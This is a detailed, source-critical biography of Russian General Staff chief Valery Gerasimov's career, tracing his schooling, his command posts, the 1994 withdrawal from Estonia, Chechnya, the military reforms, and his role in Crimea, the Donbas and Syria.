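# The military career of Valery Gerasimov, Chief of the Russian General Staff

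## From Kazan cadet to division commander, 1971 to 1997

Valery Gerasimov, a tank officer born in Kazan in 1955, has been Chief of the Russian General Staff since 9 November 2012. Since January 2023 he has also had overall command of the Russian forces fighting in Ukraine. The General Staff plans Russia's military operations and, unlike the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, commands forces in war. Gerasimov's earlier career attracts attention mainly because he has led the General Staff for longer than anyone else since the revolution of 1917.

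### Units, ranks and schools

An officer in the Soviet ground forces rose by commanding larger and larger units. In the tank troops, a new lieutenant commanded a platoon of three or four tanks. If he did well, he moved up to a company of about ten tanks and then a battalion of thirty or more. Several battalions made up a regiment, and several regiments made up a division, which had more than 10,000 men at full strength. Above the division was the combined arms army, a field formation of several divisions or brigades of infantry, tanks and artillery. Above that was the military district, a territorial command that held and trained the forces in one part of the country.

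Between one command and the next there was usually a spell as chief of staff, the officer who does a commander's planning and stands in as deputy. Nikolai Makarov, Gerasimov's predecessor as Chief of the General Staff, went through the whole sequence, according to a biography on the site of the Federation of American Scientists: chief of staff of a regiment, commander of a regiment, chief of staff of a division, commander of a division. (One account of Gerasimov's career leaves two of these rungs out, which is a reason to doubt it.)

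Russian general ranks start at about division level. English-speaking readers easily misread them, because a Russian general ranks one star below the US general with the same title. The equivalents below come from the *Russian General Officer Guide* (2022), a directory of senior commanders that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, compiled from open sources.

| Russian rank | US equivalent | Usual posts |
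|---|---|---|
| Major general | Brigadier general (one star) | Division commander, army chief of staff |
| Lieutenant general | Major general (two stars) | Army commander or army chief of staff |
| Colonel general | Lieutenant general (three stars) | Military district commander, experienced army commander |
| Army general | General (four stars) | A handful of officers at the top, Gerasimov among them since February 2013 |

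Marshal of the Russian Federation ranks higher still, but only the former defence minister Igor Sergeyev has ever held that rank.

Officers trained at three levels of school. A higher command school took young men from secondary school and commissioned them as lieutenants, in Gerasimov's case after four years. Some years later, the better officers attended their branch's academy, which opened the way to commanding a regiment or division. Tank officers went to the Malinovsky academy, and many infantry officers went to the Frunze academy. The General Staff Academy then prepared a much smaller group for the highest commands.

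Gerasimov's route through three schools, which he finished in 1977, 1987 and 1997, was not unusual. Makarov finished his three in 1971, 1979 and 1993. Yuri Baluyevsky, an earlier Chief of the General Staff, finished his in 1970, 1980 and 1990, according to the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation. Even a supply officer whose biography the Federation of American Scientists carries went through three equivalent schools, in 1973, 1981 and 1993.

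### Kazan, 1971 to 1977

Gerasimov came from a working-class family and grew up hearing stories from an uncle, a veteran who had commanded a tank company. His father applied to the Kazan Suvorov Military School for him after the fourth grade, but that year the military schools cut their programmes to two years, and Gerasimov had to wait until 1971 to enter.

The Suvorov schools are boarding schools that combine an ordinary secondary education with military subjects. The Soviet government created them in December 1943, when many of the pupils were war orphans, and named them after the eighteenth-century general Alexander Suvorov. The Kazan school dates from 1944. Pupils did not have to pursue a military career, but even around 1990 people in the Soviet army generally thought the schools gave an officer the best start.

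He left in 1973 with a gold medal, the Soviet award for top marks, and went on to the Kazan Higher Tank Command School, graduating with honours in 1977. *The story of General Gerasimov*, a largely critical portrait in Novaya Gazeta Europe, also reports the medal and says he got excellent grades at every later stage. This corroboration is useful because such claims in official Russian biographies deserve some suspicion.

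### Poland and the Far East, 1977 to 1984

Accounts of his first posts conflict. According to an older biography, still online as Internet-in-a-Box's *Valery Gerasimov*, he left the tank school to command a mechanised infantry platoon, then a company and a battalion, all in the Far Eastern Military District. The Institute for the Study of War instead places him with the Soviet garrison in Poland from 1977 to 1982. In its account, he led a platoon and then a company in the 80th Tank Regiment of the 90th Guards Tank Division, and finished as a battalion chief of staff.

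The Polish version is much better supported. It names the regiment and the division, and it has a tank school graduate serving in tanks. The army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda gave the same posting in a March 2001 profile, when Gerasimov was a serving general who could have corrected it. Later accounts may well draw on that profile, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The Polish version can also account for the other one. Gerasimov did serve in the Far East and command a battalion there, but only after 1982, and a writer shortening the list of posts could easily have moved his platoon and company commands there as well. *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov* (Thomas, 2019), a study for the US military's European Command, does not say where he served in these years, mentioning only "tank or motorized rifle assignments".

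In 1982 he transferred to the 5th Combined Arms Army in the Far East. Sources differ slightly on his posts there. The guide from the Institute for the Study of War lists him as chief of staff and then commander of an unnamed battalion, both in the 29th Motor Rifle Division. (Motor rifle troops are infantry who ride in armoured vehicles.) In a more detailed account, he was chief of staff of a tank battalion in that division's 185th Tank Regiment, then commanded his first battalion in the 231st Motor Rifle Regiment of the 40th Motor Rifle Division. The detailed account is probably right, because the guide does not identify the battalion and has acknowledged gaps in its biographies. Either way, he commanded a battalion by 1984, seven years after leaving school.

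His character in those years is harder to establish. An anonymous former subordinate told Novaya Gazeta Europe that soldiers called him "Gera", that he was a diligent chief of staff in a battalion and later in a tank regiment, and that many colleagues disliked him for rising so fast. The man also recalled that Gerasimov pressed senior officers who had fought in the Second World War for details of their combat experience, which pleased them and did not hurt his career.

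The subordinate also said that Gerasimov had carefully criticized Soviet war plans. The plan for a war with NATO called for a mass of tanks to overrun western Europe before American help could arrive. Gerasimov reportedly argued that NATO had prepared for exactly this, and that Soviet troops lacked the discipline and training to reach the English Channel. He reportedly also called the USSR entirely unprepared for information war.

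This is one unnamed man's memory, published about four decades later, after Gerasimov had taken command in Ukraine. The remark about information war fits his later reputation suspiciously well. The dates are also doubtful, because the witness describes the mid-1980s, and Gerasimov spent most of that time in a classroom. He was a battalion chief of staff in Poland and the Far East and a regimental chief of staff in Estonia, so a single subordinate is unlikely to have seen him in both jobs. The liking for military history is believable, but the rest is best treated as army gossip.

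### The academy and the Baltic, 1984 to 1993

Gerasimov entered the Malinovsky Military Armored Forces Academy in 1984 and graduated with honours in 1987. He then became chief of staff of the 228th Tank Regiment in the Baltic Military District. The regiment belonged to the 144th Guards Motor Rifle Division, which had its headquarters in Tallinn, Estonia. The 228th is listed at Keila, a small town outside Tallinn, in 1970.

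He went on to command the regiment, then became chief of staff of the division, and took command of the division in 1993. The guide from the Institute for the Study of War has a shorter version, in which he stays chief of staff of an unnamed tank regiment for six years and then takes command of a division, without first commanding a regiment or serving as a division's chief of staff. Makarov held both posts, and even the older biography that is wrong about the Far East lists Gerasimov as chief of staff of a division in the Baltic. The Institute seems to have filled a gap in the record by extending one job to cover the whole period.

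The guide also wrongly places the division in Tallinn, under the 20th Guards Army, until 1995. The 144th Division in that army is a new one that Russia formed in 2016, and no Russian division was in Tallinn in 1995.

The Soviet army had kept the division at about 15 percent of its wartime strength, some 2,000 men, planning to fill it with reservists in a war. Gerasimov was still a colonel when he took command, although the post usually carries the rank of major general.

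### Leaving Estonia, 1993 to 1994

By then the Soviet Union had dissolved. Estonia had restored its independence in August 1991, and the next month a new North Western Group of Forces replaced the Baltic Military District and took over its troops. Gerasimov's division was now a Russian formation in a foreign country whose government wanted it to leave.

The two governments had been arguing about the withdrawal since September 1991. According to the Country Studies volume on Estonia, Estonia wanted the troops out by the end of that year, but Moscow said it had nowhere to house them and could not finish before 1994. Russia later offered 2002, and then 1997, according to ERR News' *Thirty years since the last Russian forces left Estonia* (2024). Disputes over money and pensions also delayed the withdrawal. The Independent reported early in 1994 that Moscow still wanted residency rights and state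 pensions for some 10,000 retired officers living in Estonia, and $23 million from the Estonian government towards rehousing the troops.

Most of the troops left while the talks dragged on. Country Studies puts the number in Estonia at about 25,000 in January 1992, with more than 150 tanks and 300 other armoured vehicles. ERR News reports that only 7,600 military personnel and associated people remained by 1993, and The Independent estimates 2,300 troops for 1994. These counts do not all measure the same thing, but the decline is clear. Captain Aksel Heidemann, an Estonian officer who took over Russian military property at the time, also recalled in The Baltic Times' *Nations remember Russian troop withdrawal* that most of the major units had gone before August 1994. So Gerasimov, who took command in 1993, handled the last part of a long withdrawal, with perhaps 2,000 men at most. Biographies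 that credit him with bringing a division home are accurate, but the phrase suggests a larger operation than the one he handled.

The job was still awkward, mainly because of the timing. In July 1994 Russia announced that it would not meet the 31 August deadline, but on 26 July Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Lennart Meri signed an agreement that restored it. Until then, a commander in Estonia could not have known whether he had weeks or years to withdraw, and the agreement left him 36 days. On the day it was signed, the Russian army still had more than 350 armoured vehicles, several dozen tanks, hundreds of trucks and over 30 tonnes of missiles in the country, according to ERR News. The heavy equipment went first. The Moscow Times' *Last Troops Trickle Out Of Estonia And Latvia* reported that about 1,200 troops remained in the last week of August, two weeks after the last Russian tank had left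 the Baltic states.

The Moscow Times' *Troops Strip Everything and the Kitchen Sink* gives the best picture of those days, from the base at Klooga. The article mentions neither Gerasimov nor his division, but two of the division's motor rifle regiments and its artillery were based at Klooga in 1970, so these were probably his men. They had been loading trains for two days. Officers pushed their own cars up ramps into boxcars and packed dressers and mattresses around them. In the main barracks, someone had torn out all 20 radiators, the pipes, the wiring and the door knobs. Captain Ruslan Makarenko said that they had known for years they would have to leave, but that Yeltsin's late decision had made life difficult for many people. A few officers were to stay behind to lower the flags and hand the bases to the Estonians.

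Discipline was a problem. The commander of the Estonian army, Major General Aleksander Einseln, accused Russian officers of selling weapons, ammunition and trucks and pocketing the money. He said junior officers had privately told the Estonians that their orders were to take what they needed, sell what they wanted and destroy the rest. Russian commanders could not be reached for a reply. Einseln was speaking of Russian officers in general, and the article does not link Gerasimov by name to the accusation.

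The officers and their families also needed somewhere to live. Yevgeny Voznyuk, a lieutenant colonel at Klooga, had gone to see the new base near Smolensk, in western Russia. "It was a wheat field," he said, with some tents on it and the foundations of the apartment blocks. The US government had foreseen the housing problem and used it as leverage. A White House (1994) briefing in July put American aid for housing officers from the Baltic states at $160 million. But the apartments near Smolensk were still unfinished that August, so the aid could not house the families on the trains there.

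Accounts also differ on when the division moved. One history of the unit places it at Yelnya, in the Smolensk region, by 1993, already converted into a depot for weapons and equipment. Novaya Gazeta Europe dates the move to August 1994, under Gerasimov's supervision. The later date is better supported, because troops bound for Smolensk were still loading at Klooga in the last days of that month. Clinton (1994), in *Statement on Withdrawal of Russian Forces From Eastern Europe*, announced the end of the withdrawal from Estonia and Latvia on 31 August. Some equipment may have gone ahead in 1993, or the division may have been converted only on paper at first. Gerasimov kept his command until 1995, though by then it may have been closer to a guarded depot than to a fighting division.

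### The General Staff Academy, 1995 to 1997

In 1995 the army sent Gerasimov to the General Staff Academy. His selection is usually attributed to his performance in the withdrawal, which is plausible, since he had met a deadline the Russian government itself had tried to drop. But he was an obvious candidate anyway, having graduated with honours from two schools and commanded a division. Makarov went to the academy at the same stage of his career, and his published biography includes nothing comparable to the withdrawal.

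Gerasimov graduated in 1997, again with honours, 20 years after his commission. Baluyevsky had also taken 20 years to reach the same point and Makarov 22, so the rise that annoyed Gerasimov's colleagues was quick but not extraordinary for a future Chief of the General Staff. He was 42 and had not yet been to war when he moved up to first deputy commander of the 1st Guards Tank Army near Moscow.

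## Chechnya and the military districts, 1997 to 2012

Gerasimov spent about a year with the tank army near Moscow. In 1998, according to the Institute for the Study of War, he moved to the 58th Combined Arms Army, headquartered at Vladikavkaz in the North Caucasus. He arrived as first deputy commander, a year before Russia went back to war in neighbouring Chechnya, and stayed until 2003.

### Second in command in Chechnya

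Chechnya, a small and mostly Muslim republic on Russia's southern edge, fought the Russian army to a standstill between 1994 and 1996 and then largely ran its own affairs. In August 1999 fighters from Chechnya crossed into neighboring Dagestan, to the east. Russia sent ground troops back into Chechnya that autumn and took Grozny, the capital, early in 2000. The war then became a long series of ambushes, mines and raids. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes the 58th Army as Russia's main military force in the Caucasus in those years.

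During this posting, under army commander Vladimir Shamanov, Gerasimov's title changed from first deputy commander to chief of staff. The change was smaller than it sounds because, according to *The Future of Russia's Military Elite* (Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues, 2026), a Russian chief of staff generally also holds the title of first deputy commander.

As chief of staff, Gerasimov was responsible for the army's operational planning and logistics. If a commander decided to take a village, the chief of staff and his officers worked out which units would go, by which roads and in what order, and how fuel, ammunition and food would reach them. They wrote the orders, followed the fighting as reports came in, and changed the plan when it went wrong. Biographies of Gerasimov usually cover this work in a phrase and do not list the operations he planned, so it is hard to judge how well he did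 it.

The newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva reported on 16 January 2023 that attackers had ambushed a convoy carrying Gerasimov, by then a major general, near the village of Bamut in western Chechnya, and that he had fought them with a rifle until reinforcements arrived. The article appeared five days after he took command in Ukraine and more than 20 years after the event. Senior officers had to travel on dangerous roads in Chechnya, so an ambush is quite believable, but a newspaper introducing a new wartime commander had reason to include a flattering detail like the rifle.

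### The arrest of Yury Budanov

In March 2000 Colonel Yury Budanov, who commanded a tank regiment in Chechnya, abducted and strangled Elza Kungayeva, an 18-year-old Chechen woman. Gerasimov took part in his arrest. Anna Politkovskaya, the Novaya Gazeta reporter who covered the war, praised him for it, and the BBC repeated her praise in a profile in November 2012. She was one of the war's fiercest critics and had no reason to flatter a Russian general, so this is better evidence of character than anything in an official biography. (The long portrait in Novaya Gazeta Europe, which journalists from her old newspaper founded, omits the arrest.)

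Later events suggest that the arrest took some courage. Budanov's defenders said that Kungayeva was a sniper and that he had killed her in a fit of rage while interrogating her. According to an opinion column in The Moscow Times (2011), he had also been accused of rape, and prosecutors later played down what he had done. In 2002 the Serbsky Institute, a psychiatric centre in Moscow, ruled that he had been temporarily insane. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, Politkovskaya attributed that ruling largely to Tamara Pechernikova, a psychiatrist who had been at the institute for 52 years and whom she linked to the confinement of Soviet dissidents.

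A court nevertheless sentenced Budanov to ten years in 2003. *Russian Judge accused of passing Anna Politkovskaya secret material about Yury Budanov* (2006), from the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group in Ukraine, reports that the judge, Vladimir Bukreyev, later faced a case of his own, and that his lawyers were sure it was connected with the sentence.

The Moscow Times column describes Shamanov as Budanov's superior officer and most vocal supporter. For three years of Budanov's sentence, Shamanov was governor of the region where Budanov was imprisoned. Gerasimov had therefore helped arrest a man whom his own commander would publicly defend. It is less clear whether Shamanov objected at the time of the arrest.

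One arrest is weak evidence of how an army behaved, though. Sergey Krivenko, who heads the Russian soldiers' rights movement Citizen. Army. Law, told Novaya Gazeta Europe that numerous war crimes took place under Gerasimov in Chechnya and went unpunished. The interview was mostly about Ukraine, and Krivenko named no Chechen case. One of the specific cases close to Gerasimov's command is Katyr-Yurt, a Chechen village that Russian forces bombed in February 2000 in an operation under Shamanov. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for killing civilians there.

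Gerasimov was Shamanov's chief of staff in the 58th Army at the time. This does not show that he planned the bombing, because Shamanov was also running a larger group of forces in western Chechnya. But it does mean that Politkovskaya's praise is best read as applying only to how Gerasimov handled one officer's crime, so her praise and Krivenko's charge could both be right.

### Army commander, and the battle of Galashki

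Shamanov left for politics late in 2000. Gerasimov stood in for him and became commander in his own right in February 2001, at 45.

One of his tasks was to secure the borders of Ingushetia, the republic between Vladikavkaz and Chechnya, against fighters coming from Chechnya and from Georgia to the south. This comes from a July 2001 report by the Russian news group RBK, in which federal troops denied destroying a chapel in Ingushetia. Fighters still got through. In September 2002 a band under Ruslan Gelayev, one of the best-known Chechen field commanders, crossed from Georgia and reached the Ingush village of Galashki.

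Gerasimov personally led the operation against Gelayev's fighters. His troops retook the village, and on 26 September the newspaper Kommersant reported that the operation was over. Three weeks later the army's newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, published an account under the headline "Defeat", and later biographies call the battle a rout. It was a Russian victory, but Gelayev escaped and stayed at large until his death in Dagestan in early 2004. The more admiring accounts tend to omit that the battle took place on ground Gerasimov's army was supposed to be protecting.

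### Seven posts in under ten years

After the 58th Army, Gerasimov moved constantly.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| March 2003 to April 2005 | Chief of staff, Far Eastern Military District |
| April 2005 to 2006 | Head of the Main Directorate of Combat Training |
| 2006 | Chief of staff, North Caucasus Military District |
| December 2006 or 2007 to February 2009 | Commander, Leningrad Military District |
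| February 2009 to 2010 | Commander, Moscow Military District |
| December 2010 to April 2012 | Deputy Chief of the General Staff |
| April to November 2012 | Commander, Central Military District |

The sources disagree about several of these dates. The disagreement over the start of his Leningrad command is the easiest to explain. His official biography gives December 2006, while The Moscow Times' *Who Is New Chief of Russian Forces in Ukraine Valery Gerasimov?* and Gorenburg and colleagues give 2007. An officer appointed in December may well not take over until January, so both dates can be right.

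Novaya Gazeta Europe says Gerasimov commanded the North Caucasus district in 2006. It probably should have said he was chief of staff, since Gorenburg and colleagues do not include the North Caucasus in their full list of the districts he commanded. In one passage, they mistakenly put his time at the training directorate before his Far Eastern post. Elsewhere they say he went from the directorate to a job as a district chief of staff, which fits the table if they mean the North Caucasus. They also place the directorate under the defence ministry, although other accounts place it under the General Staff.

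### Crime and desertion in the Leningrad district

Gerasimov's admirers credit him with a large fall in crime and desertion in the Leningrad district. They also say human rights activists thought well of him because he treated subordinates with respect and was willing to talk to civil society groups. These claims seem to come from a report in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, on his introduction as the new Moscow commander in February 2009.

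The claim that Gerasimov reduced crime and desertion in the Leningrad Military District usually appears without figures, and the army itself counted the offences, so a commander could improve the numbers by recording fewer of them. A bigger problem is that Russia was shortening conscript service at the same time, from two years to 18 months for men called up in 2007, and to 12 months from 2008. Much of the violence in Russian barracks came from second-year conscripts abusing new ones, which was a common reason for running away. Shorter service should therefore have reduced both crime and desertion in every district, whoever was in command. Crediting Gerasimov would require evidence that Leningrad improved faster than the other districts.

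The part about activists is harder to explain away because it concerns how he behaved, not what his staff reported. But a former General Staff officer told Novaya Gazeta Europe that Gerasimov loves his superiors and openly despises his subordinates. That officer spoke anonymously, was angry about Ukraine, and was describing a much later period. Gerasimov may have been courteous to visitors and harsh with his staff, or he may have changed as he rose.

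### Supporting the reforms

He moved to Moscow just as the army began its most drastic reorganisation since the Soviet collapse. Anatoly Serdyukov, a civilian defence minister, and Nikolai Makarov, the Chief of the General Staff, ran it between 2008 and 2012. Gorenburg and colleagues report that the reforms abolished 35 percent of officer posts. The number of generals fell from 1,107 to 886 and colonels from 25,665 to 9,114. Before the cuts, the army had more colonels and lieutenant colonels than junior officers. It had one officer for every 2.5 enlisted men, and the ministry wanted one for every 15.

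The reformers also replaced the ground forces' divisions with smaller brigades, and in 2010 they merged six military districts into four. Many officers hated these changes. Gerasimov backed them publicly, and in 2010 Rossiyskaya Gazeta included him in an article about combat generals who supported the reform.

Gerasimov may well have meant his public support for the reform. He had commanded one of the old army's undermanned divisions in Estonia, and had then fought a war in which the army needed units ready to deploy. But the support is weak evidence of what he thought, because a serving district commander who opposed his minister in a government newspaper would soon have lost his post. His career also benefited from the reform. It abolished his command by merging the Moscow and Leningrad districts into a new Western district under Arkady Bakhin, but in December 2010 he became one of Makarov's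 deputies.

Through these changes, he commanded the Victory Day parade on Red Square every year from 2009 to 2012. In late April 2012 he took over the Central district, which combined the old Siberian and Volga-Ural districts, and he stayed for about six months. Serdyukov lost his post that November in a corruption scandal. *Gerasimov New Head of General Staff* (Krainova, 2012) reported that the new minister, Sergei Shoigu, chose Gerasimov to replace Makarov.

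### How typical was this career?

*The Future of Russia’s Military Elite* makes it possible to compare Gerasimov with other generals in some detail. CNA, a US research organisation that works mainly for the US military, published it on 10 August 2026, and the US European Command paid for it. Gorenburg and colleagues built four datasets from public sources, mostly in Russian:

- promotions of more than 2,000 generals and admirals
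- some 490 recipients of the Hero of Russia award since 2022
- 41 senior figures dismissed or arrested during the war in Ukraine
- the careers of about 125 top commanders since 2000, which they compiled with the help of an AI model and then checked by hand

The study has gaps in its data and some inconsistencies. It gives the number of generals as 2,113 in one place and 2,281 in another. It also states that only one of six heads of the training directorate had commanded an army, although Gerasimov and Shamanov both headed the directorate and had commanded the 58th Army. These problems are unlikely to change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

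The strongest finding is that officers who reached the one-star rank of major general before 46 were more likely to reach three or four stars. The median age at promotion to major general was 48.6 for officers who finished with one star, 46.8 for those who reached two, 43.9 for three and 39.6 for four. Gorenburg and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict who would reach four stars, using age at promotion to major general, branch of service and whether the officer already held the Hero of Russia award. Only age had a statistically significant effect. In the model, an officer who became a major general at 38 had a 40 percent chance of reaching four stars, compared with 19 percent for one promoted at 40.

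Retirement rules probably explain some of this. Russian generals have normally had to retire by a fixed age, so a man who gets his first star at 50 has little time to earn three more. The dataset contains only generals, so it cannot be used to explain why some colonels become generals early.

Gerasimov was between 39 and 45 when he became a general. He was still a colonel while commanding his division in 1995, and Krasnaya Zvezda called him "General Gerasimov" in a headline in March 2001, six months before he turned 46. He therefore met the cut-off whatever the exact date. He was most likely promoted in 1997 or 1998, at about 42, because officers who leave the General Staff Academy as colonels usually become generals soon afterwards. That would make him young for a new general but a little old for a future four-star one. Under the model, his chance of a fourth star would have been less than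 one in five. He got it in February 2013 at 57, almost exactly the median age.

He fits much better with the study's other main pattern, in which officers on the main command track often hold the same level of job several times in different regions. Of 41 men who commanded military districts after 2000, 12 commanded more than one, and these 12 filled nearly half of the appointments. Gerasimov commanded three, after two spells as a district chief of staff. He appears seven times in the dataset of top commanders, more than anyone else.

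Gorenburg and colleagues suggest that the army treats this repetition as a qualification, a sign that an officer can adapt. They also suggest that the army keeps rotating a small pool of trusted officers. Gerasimov's case does not settle which explanation is right. He spent less time in each district than the 2.9 years that commanders averaged between 2000 and 2010, so he had little time to prove himself in any of them, and his transfer to Moscow coincided with the reform.

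Gerasimov's years in Chechnya probably helped his career, but the North Caucasus was not the most reliable route to promotion. Of 28 senior officers who passed through the North Caucasus district, 11 reached the top posts, compared with 19 of 30 from the quiet Siberian district. Of the 16 who served in the 58th Army, 6 reached those posts. Still, two of the four Chiefs of the General Staff since 2000, Gerasimov and Anatoly Kvashnin, came from the North Caucasus district.

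Those four had unusually broad careers, according to *Russia's Next Top General* (Gorenburg, Waller and colleagues, 2026). They tended to combine field command with experience on the central staff, which few other senior officers did. Gerasimov's important posting was therefore probably the one in December 2010, which gave him a senior job in the General Staff. He still differs from his predecessors in how often he repeated the same level of command. Gorenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether this is peculiar to his career or the start of a new pattern, because he has been Chief of the General Staff for so long that there is no successor to compare him with.

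## Chief of the General Staff before the full-scale war, 2012 to 2021

President Vladimir Putin dismissed Serdyukov on 6 November 2012 and made Sergei Shoigu defence minister. Makarov had been Serdyukov's partner in the army reforms, so he was unlikely to last long after that. Russian military reforms are usually named after the men in charge, and *Understanding Senior Leadership Dynamics within the Russian Military*, from the US think tank CSIS, lists "Serdyukov-Makarov's reform" among several. Some reports said Makarov resigned, but formally Putin dismissed him. On 9 November Putin approved Shoigu's choice of Gerasimov to replace him. The job came with the title of first deputy defence minister, and Gerasimov joined Russia's Security Council six days later.

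Shoigu liked to stress personal ties when he appointed people but mentioned none with Gerasimov, so the appointment is usually attributed to Gerasimov's experience, which is a reasonable inference. Shoigu had made his name running the emergencies ministry and needed someone who knew the army. Gerasimov had commanded in wartime and already knew the General Staff. As one of Makarov's deputies, according to Thomas, he had worked on digital command systems, joint air defence with other former Soviet states and talks with NATO. It probably also helped that he had supported the reforms without running them, which left him free to undo parts of them.

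Putin told him to rearm the forces, improve their structure and command, and put relations with the arms industry on a stable footing.

### What the General Staff does

The Russian General Staff has no single US equivalent. Waller and Gorenburg (2024), in *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces*, compare it to the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff combined, plus some of the tasks of the US regional commands.

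In a war, the president and the defence minister decide what to do, and the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate turns their decisions into directives and combat orders. These go to the military districts, which become joint commands in wartime and direct the troops in their area. Since 2014 the General Staff has followed the results in real time from the National Defence Management Centre, a command post in Moscow. The General Staff controls the nuclear forces directly rather than through the districts. It also contains the military intelligence service, still widely known by its old initials, GRU, and a directorate that plans the call-up of conscripts and reservists.

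The General Staff also tries to predict future wars. Its officers compare the fighting power of Russia and possible enemies, a calculation they call the correlation of forces, and use the result to propose the army's size and weapons. In 2013 Putin gave the General Staff the added task of coordinating other parts of the government on defence. Thomas reports that 49 state bodies worked on the defence plan for 2016 to 2020. It is less clear how much Gerasimov could demand of them, because influence in Moscow depends heavily on access to Putin.

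The chief has command authority over all the armed forces, alongside the president and the defense minister, and they are reportedly the only three people with access to Russia's nuclear weapons. The president appoints him, but as first deputy minister he answers to the minister. Earlier chiefs fought their ministers over who was in charge, as Kvashnin did with Sergeyev in the late 1990s and Baluyevsky did with Serdyukov in 2007 and 2008. Waller and Gorenburg credit the Serdyukov-Makarov reforms with ending the overlap in responsibilities by giving planning and operations to the General Staff and leaving matters such as budgets to the rest of the ministry. Shoigu and Gerasimov then got on well for more than a decade.

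The chief does not decide whether Russia goes to war. Waller and Gorenburg write that, as far as anyone knows, chiefs have advised on whether and how an operation could work and left it to the minister to say whether it was wise. This is hard to check because private advice to Putin rarely becomes public.

### Changes to the forces

In December 2012 Gerasimov announced that Russia would keep conscription and adjust some of the reforms. The army still came to rely more on contract soldiers, who volunteer for pay. By one set of estimates, the number of conscripts fell from about 317,000 around 2012 to 297,000 around 2015, while the number of contract soldiers rose from about 190,000 to 352,000. Thomas reports that by 2017 each regiment and brigade had two battalions of contract soldiers and one of conscripts. A brigade could therefore send most of its infantry abroad without sending conscripts,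 while the country kept a supply of trained reservists for a larger war.

The ground forces also brought back some divisions, including the 144th, though many were smaller than the old ones.

In March 2013 Gerasimov announced a Special Operations Forces Command, with an estimated 1,000 to 2,500 people including support staff. Russia already had thousands of Spetsnaz, or special forces, troops, but they mainly scouted and carried out sabotage for larger formations. The new command could carry out missions on its own, and analysts often compare it to the US Army's Delta Force. They disagree about whether it reports directly to the General Staff or through the GRU.

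His record on rearmament is harder to judge. In May 2012 Putin ordered that modern weapons make up 70 percent of the armed forces' equipment by 2020. In a December 2017 article Gerasimov gave a figure of 74 percent for the strategic nuclear forces alone. Thomas concludes that he did "quite well" if the numbers are correct, but Putin's target applied to the armed forces as a whole. Gerasimov's statement that combat capability rose by 30 percent in 2014 is even less useful without a definition of combat capability.

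Russian defence spending, adjusted for purchasing power, rose by 90 percent between 2005 and 2018, so any competent chief would have overseen some modernisation. Gerasimov also made decisions jointly with Shoigu and Putin, which makes it difficult to say which changes were his own.

### Crimea and the Donbas

Gerasimov seems to have been absent when Putin decided to seize Crimea from Ukraine. Putin later said that at the end of an all-night meeting on 22 and 23 February 2014, he told four colleagues to start work on it. Shoigu was apparently one of them.

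The General Staff became important in carrying out the decision. On 24 February, Russian aircraft secretly brought a GRU Spetsnaz unit to Sevastopol. Three days later, masked men without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. They probably came from the GRU's Spetsnaz and the new special operations command, both under Gerasimov. His staff probably also planned the exercises near Ukraine's border, which involved around 40,000 troops by April and put pressure on the government in Kyiv. The European Union sanctioned him that month for the build-up. His own orders remain secret, so his role in these events is inferred from the chain of command.

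The Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, is a more disputed case. Separatists seized towns there in spring 2014, and Russia denied sending troops to help them. Gerasimov told foreign military attachés that December that Russia was not a party to the conflict. This was untrue. Satellite images, captured soldiers and soldiers' own photographs showed that Russian forces were there. By outside estimates, 1,000 to 4,000 regular Russian troops fought around Ilovaisk in August 2014, where they defeated the Ukrainian army, and perhaps 10,000 fought at Debaltseve early the next year. In 2021 a Russian court document in a bribery case about army food referred to Russian units stationed in the Donbas, and the authorities quickly took it offline.

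The evidence for Gerasimov's personal command is much weaker, because it comes from Ukrainian agencies:

- In August 2015 the Security Service of Ukraine named him as the overall Russian commander at Ilovaisk.
- Ukrainian military intelligence named one of his deputies, Colonel General Sergei Istrakov, as one of the most senior officers running the Donbas operation as of early 2015.

Ukraine had an interest in tracing the war to the top of the Russian army. Separatist leaders in Donetsk lent some support to the claim about Istrakov when they publicly gave him a watch in 2017 to thank him for helping to build their republic. The claim about Gerasimov has no comparable support, but it is still plausible because regular troops would hardly have crossed the border in such numbers without the General Staff.

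Gerasimov probably had less control over the irregular fighters. Igor Girkin, a retired Russian security officer, led the group that seized the town of Sloviansk in April 2014. The European Union listed him as GRU staff, but Girkin has insisted that nobody in Moscow ordered the attack.

As late as 9 December 2021, Gerasimov called reports of a coming Russian invasion a lie. He also warned Kyiv that day against trying to settle the Donbas conflict by force.

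### Syria and "limited action"

Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, after President Bashar al-Assad asked for help in the civil war. This time the government did not hide the operation, so the command arrangements are better known. Alexander Dvornikov, the first Russian commander there, later wrote that the General Staff did the general planning and the force commander did the detailed planning.

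A cell in the Main Operations Directorate in Moscow drew up the initial plan for an operation in Syria and found the resources. The commander at the Khmeimim air base then completed the plan. His headquarters had separate planning cells for different parts of the country, and Russian advisers worked inside the larger Syrian units to make sure those units followed the plan. A group of officers from the directorate also worked at Khmeimim, overseeing the campaign for Moscow. The Syrian general staff was supposed to contribute, but it was incompetent in the judgment of the US analyst Michael Kofman, and this left more of the work to the Russian commander.

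Gerasimov told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2017 that he reported to Shoigu every morning and evening, and that Shoigu reported to Putin in person once or twice a week. He was therefore closely involved in the campaign, though the division of labour makes him more responsible for its overall course than for how any one battle went. Putin made him a Hero of Russia in 2016 for his part in the campaign.

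Some of his claims about the war are doubtful. He said that without Russia, Islamic State would have held all of Syria within a couple of months, but most of the early Russian strikes seem to have hit other opposition groups, some of them with Western or Turkish backing. According to Thomas, he also described a principle of "one target—one bomb". Russian pilots flew 1,292 bombing missions in the first month, mostly with unguided bombs, so the principle can at best apply to later operations.

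On 2 March 2019 (the date given in MEMRI's *Russian First Deputy Defense Minister Gerasimov*), Gerasimov presented the lessons of Syria to the Academy of Military Sciences, a Russian learned society for military theory. He described a "strategy of limited action", in which Russia would pursue limited aims abroad with a small, self-sufficient force. The force would need better information than the enemy, have its command and supply systems ready in advance, and deploy in secret. In Syria, Russia had mainly provided aircraft, ships, advisers and special forces, while Syrian troops, Iranian-backed militias and mercenaries from the Russian Wagner Group did much of the ground fighting.

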